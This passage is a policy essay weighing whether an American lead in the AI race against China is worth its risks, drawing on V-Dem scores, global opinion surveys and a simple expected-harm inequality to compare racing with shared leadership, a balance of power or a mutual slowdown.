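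China has since moved away from that type. It abolished presidential term limits in 2018, and Xi has purged many senior officers. If Amodei is right that AI can replace human enforcers, AI would weaken the remaining restraint too. China could be fairly cautious now and much less cautious after gaining a decisive advantage. Weeks's reasoning would apply equally to an American president whom nobody could remove.

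Scholars also disagree about what China wants. *What Does China Want?* (Kang, Wong and Chan, 2025) draws on 12,000 articles and hundreds of Xi's speeches to conclude that China is a status quo power that cares about its borders, sovereignty and foreign trade. *The Challenge of Studying What China Wants* (Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues, 2026) disputes this. ChinaMed (2026) carries the objection that China has taken more risks as its capabilities have grown, and that the original article overlooks its clashes with its neighbours. Speeches are also weak evidence of what a government would do with powers it has never had. Even the limited aims described in the original article include Taiwan, whose 23 million people govern themselves.

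A state can do a great deal of damage without invading anyone. Anthropic points out that if a Chinese laboratory had built a model like Mythos first, the Chinese government could have used it to break into American infrastructure. Most governments with such a model would be tempted to spy with it, so the argument holds even if China is not unusually aggressive, and a Brazilian official might have the same worry about the United States.

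### The American record

In *Covert Regime Change* (2018), the political scientist Lindsey O'Rourke counted 64 covert and 6 open American attempts to change foreign governments between 1947 and 1989. The United States helped overthrow elected leaders in Iran in 1953 and Guatemala in 1954. China has not fought a full-scale war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979. In 2026 the United States joined Israel in a war against Iran. President Trump has also repeatedly threatened to take control of Greenland, which belongs to a NATO ally, according to Cyprus Mail's *Global perceptions of US fall below Russia under Trump, survey finds* (2026).

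Defenders can answer that the United States had far more opportunity. China was poor and militarily weak for most of those decades, so its record is weak evidence of how it would behave with American power. The Soviet Union is a better comparison, and it sent tanks into Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968 to stop allies from going their own way. American troops left France after it told them to go in 1966, and they left the Philippines after its senate rejected a new treaty on American bases in 1991. Both cases are good evidence that an ally could defy Washington on something important without being invaded.

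American superiority has also had limits. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, notes that the United States failed to get the governments it wanted in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq although it was much stronger than its opponents. Those failures made later presidents more reluctant to occupy countries. A decisive advantage in AI is supposed to remove such limits, so a future American government may attempt more than past ones did.

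### Checks on power and what weakens them

The defence depends heavily on the claim that democracies correct their mistakes. For example, in 2013 newspapers published documents from Edward Snowden, a contractor, showing that the National Security Agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. A federal appeals court ruled the programme unlawful in May 2015, and Congress voted to end it a month later. Reporters, judges and elected politicians all helped bring about this change, and no Chinese institution could have forced a similar one on the security services in Beijing.

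The correction took 14 years from the start of the programme, mainly because hardly anyone outside the government knew about it. The correction protected Americans, but Congress left the agency free to collect foreigners' messages without individual warrants, and foreigners could not object by voting. American democracy is therefore a weaker safeguard for people outside the United States than the defence suggests.

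American checks on power have also weakened. V-Dem, a project based in Sweden, asks experts on each country to score its political system and combines the scores into indices from 0 to 1. On the liberal democracy index, the United States fell from 0.75 in 2024 to 0.57 in 2025, its largest one-year fall since the data begin in 1789. Among more than 25,000 yearly scores for all countries, only 36 show a larger drop from the previous year. The 2025 score has a likely range of 0.51 to 0.62, all of it far below the 2024 score.

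The largest falls were in oversight of the president and government, the rule of law and media freedom. Those checks would matter most if a president had powerful AI. Suffrage and freedom of association changed little or not at all, and V-Dem rescores elections only in years with national ones. Verfassungsblog's *Losing Liberal Democracy* reports that V-Dem still counts the United States as a democracy with free and fair elections, but no longer as a liberal one. V-Dem called the November 2026 midterms a critical test but has not yet published scores for them.

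A defender can reply that China remains near the bottom of the same index, and that the United States could fall much further and still be easier to correct than China. But the US decline makes it harder to assume that a democracy that wins the race will remain one. A decisive advantage would go to whichever government was in office at the time, and if the advantage were permanent, that government's faults might be permanent too.

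Powerful AI could also weaken the checks that still work, as Amodei himself warns. The press learned of the phone programme because a worker had doubts, and an agency run on AI would employ fewer people who could leak. Congress would have to pass the legal limits Amodei wants before a decisive advantage arrived, while it could still enforce them.

### What people in other countries think

People outside the United States are less inclined than they were to see American leadership as the lesser danger. *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S.* (Schulman, Silver and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 42,151 people in 36 countries, conducted between February and May. China was more popular than the United States in most of the countries, and the United States was more popular in only six: India, Israel, Japan, the Philippines, Poland and South Korea. In 20 countries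 with yearly surveys, the median share with a good opinion of the United States fell from 58 to 36 per cent between 2023 and 2026, while China's rose from 32 to 46 per cent.

| Median share who agree | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Its government respects its people's freedoms (36 countries) | 39% | 26% |
| It interferes in other countries' affairs (17 middle-income countries) | 75% | 45% |
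| It is a reliable partner (17 middle-income countries) | 49% | 69% |

Respondents seem to draw the same distinction as Amodei's critics. More of them think the United States respects freedom at home than think China does, but more also think the United States meddles abroad. India, Japan and the Philippines, which have territorial disputes with China, still prefer the United States. Malaysia has such a dispute too, but it prefers China by 56 points. Canadians and Mexicans, who live next to the United States, now also prefer China.

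These are general opinions of countries at a particular moment. Axios' *China surpasses U.S. in global favorability, poll finds* (2026) notes that the interviews overlapped with the American and Israeli strikes on Iran. The Democracy Perception Index, another survey, covered 98 countries and found net opinion of the United States at −16 per cent, against +7 for China. But Democracy Without Borders warns that favourable answers from countries with restricted media may reflect what the state tells people.

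Questions about AI give a different result. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) reports that, across 25 countries, a median of 37 per cent trusted the United States to regulate AI well, compared with 27 per cent for China and 53 per cent for the European Union. In a 2026 poll of 15 countries, described in The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race*, people most trusted models from their own country, then Japanese models, with American ones just behind. More than three-quarters wanted their data to stay in their own country. These surveys give some support for preferring a Western-led order to a Chinese-led one, but no sign that people want either superpower in charge.

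### The comparison as an inequality

Even someone who would much rather live under American than Chinese dominance need not support a race. Mateusz separates the claim that an American victory would be good from the claim that racing is the best way to protect American values, because racing has risks of its own. Racing is justified only if:

f × D > r × K

Racing lowers the chance of authoritarian dominance by f and raises the chance of war or loss of control by r. D is the harm of authoritarian dominance, and K is the harm of war or loss of control. The numbers below are invented. In both columns, K is three times D.

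| | A defender's numbers | A critic's numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of authoritarian dominance without racing, then with it | 40%, then 15% | 15%, then 10% |
| Chance of war or loss of control without racing, then with it | 10%, then 15% | 10%, then 20% |
| f × D | 0.25 × 1 = 0.25 | 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 |
| r × K | 0.05 × 3 = 0.15 | 0.10 × 3 = 0.30 |
| Result | Race | Do not race |

The defender has to be right about both probabilities, because either of the critic's estimates is enough to defeat the case for racing. If racing reduces the chance of authoritarian dominance by only 5 points, as the critic thinks, the defender's left side falls to 0.05 and the case fails. It also fails if racing adds 10 points to the chance of catastrophe, because the right side rises to 0.30.

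The result also depends on how bad each outcome would be. With the defender's probabilities, racing is worthwhile only if a catastrophe would be less than five times as bad as authoritarian dominance. With the critic's, dominance would have to be more than twice as bad as a catastrophe. The case for racing therefore depends on the claim that AI could make repression permanent. A dictatorship that lasted 40 years would be terrible, but few people would accept much extra risk of extinction to avoid it.

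The inequality is still too kind to racing, because it counts American dominance as harmless. Let g be the rise in the chance of American dominance, and U the harm of that dominance compared with a world nobody dominates. The condition becomes:

f × D > r × K + g × U

Suppose racing raises the chance of American dominance from 10 to 50 per cent. On the defender's other numbers, racing is worthwhile only if 0.25 is greater than 0.15 + 0.40U. U must therefore be below 0.25, meaning the defender has to think American dominance less than a quarter as bad as authoritarian dominance. A reader might readily accept that after looking at France in 1966, but might not after looking at Guatemala in 1954 or V-Dem's latest scores.

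The probabilities f and r depend mostly on what China would do and how hard superintelligence is to control. Experts disagree widely about both questions, and no survey or historical record can give a value for either probability. The evidence on surveillance is relevant to D, and the American record is relevant to U.

### The charge of a false choice

The defender's 40 per cent figure is for a case in which the United States holds back alone while China carries on. Critics say this is a false choice, because the United States could also share leadership, accept a balance among several powers or negotiate a mutual slowdown. Defenders reply, fairly, that none of these arrangements exists. But the entente does not exist either, and Anthropic still has to persuade Washington to secure the lead it wants. Each option, including the entente, should be judged by what would have to be true for it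 to work.

**Shared leadership** would have to give other countries a way to stop the United States from misusing the strongest models, and seats on a council would not be enough. The Netherlands and Taiwan have some power through their control over chipmaking, but mainly over future chips, not those already in American data centres. Before the lead became decisive, allies would also need joint control over the largest data centres or their own copies of the best models. Europe's better reputation for regulating AI might make such an arrangement more acceptable to outsiders. Sharing control would reduce U, the harm of the winner's dominance, but it would do little about r if China was left out, since Beijing would still face a coalition trying to get ahead of it.

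**A balance of several powers** requires that no country be able to disarm the others, even with much better AI. Bauschard favours something close to this. He wants the United States to keep pace with China in areas such as drones and cyberdefence, and thinks a lead matters only when it lets one side do something the other cannot counter. Anthropic lends this idea some support in its own paper, where it says that neither side will reach a point of conclusive victory. If so, no country needs to win, although Anthropic would still rather have democracies ahead.

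A balance of power would not improve the position of Chinese citizens, which is one of Amodei's objections to it. It could also be dangerous. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, evenly matched rivals take the fewest precautions, and Mateusz warns of a new cold war, with proxy wars and AI close to nuclear weapons. The powers would at least have to agree on safety limits and keep AI out of nuclear command. China says it favours a multipolar world, but the Munich Security Conference's *Munich Security Report 2025* (2025) observes that China has blocked serious attempts to reform the UN Security Council and often uses its power in ways that contradict its stated principles.

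**A mutual slowdown** comes out best under the inequality, if the two countries could achieve one. If it cut the chance of war or loss of control to 5 per cent, compared with the defender's 15 per cent under racing, then racing would add 10 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe, which counts as 0.30 in the inequality. Racing would be justified only if the treaty left the chance of authoritarian dominance above 45 per cent, which is higher than the defender expects if America holds back alone. Even a treaty with some cheating would therefore be better than a race.

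Widespread cheating would bring back the danger the treaty was meant to remove. If it raised the chance of catastrophe to 10 per cent and that of authoritarian dominance to 40 per cent, the risks would match the defender's original estimates, and racing would again be the better choice. Both governments would therefore have to let inspectors check their largest data centres, and be able to resume development quickly if the other cheated. They would also need a limit that Beijing did not think would keep it in second place and Washington did not think would give away its lead.
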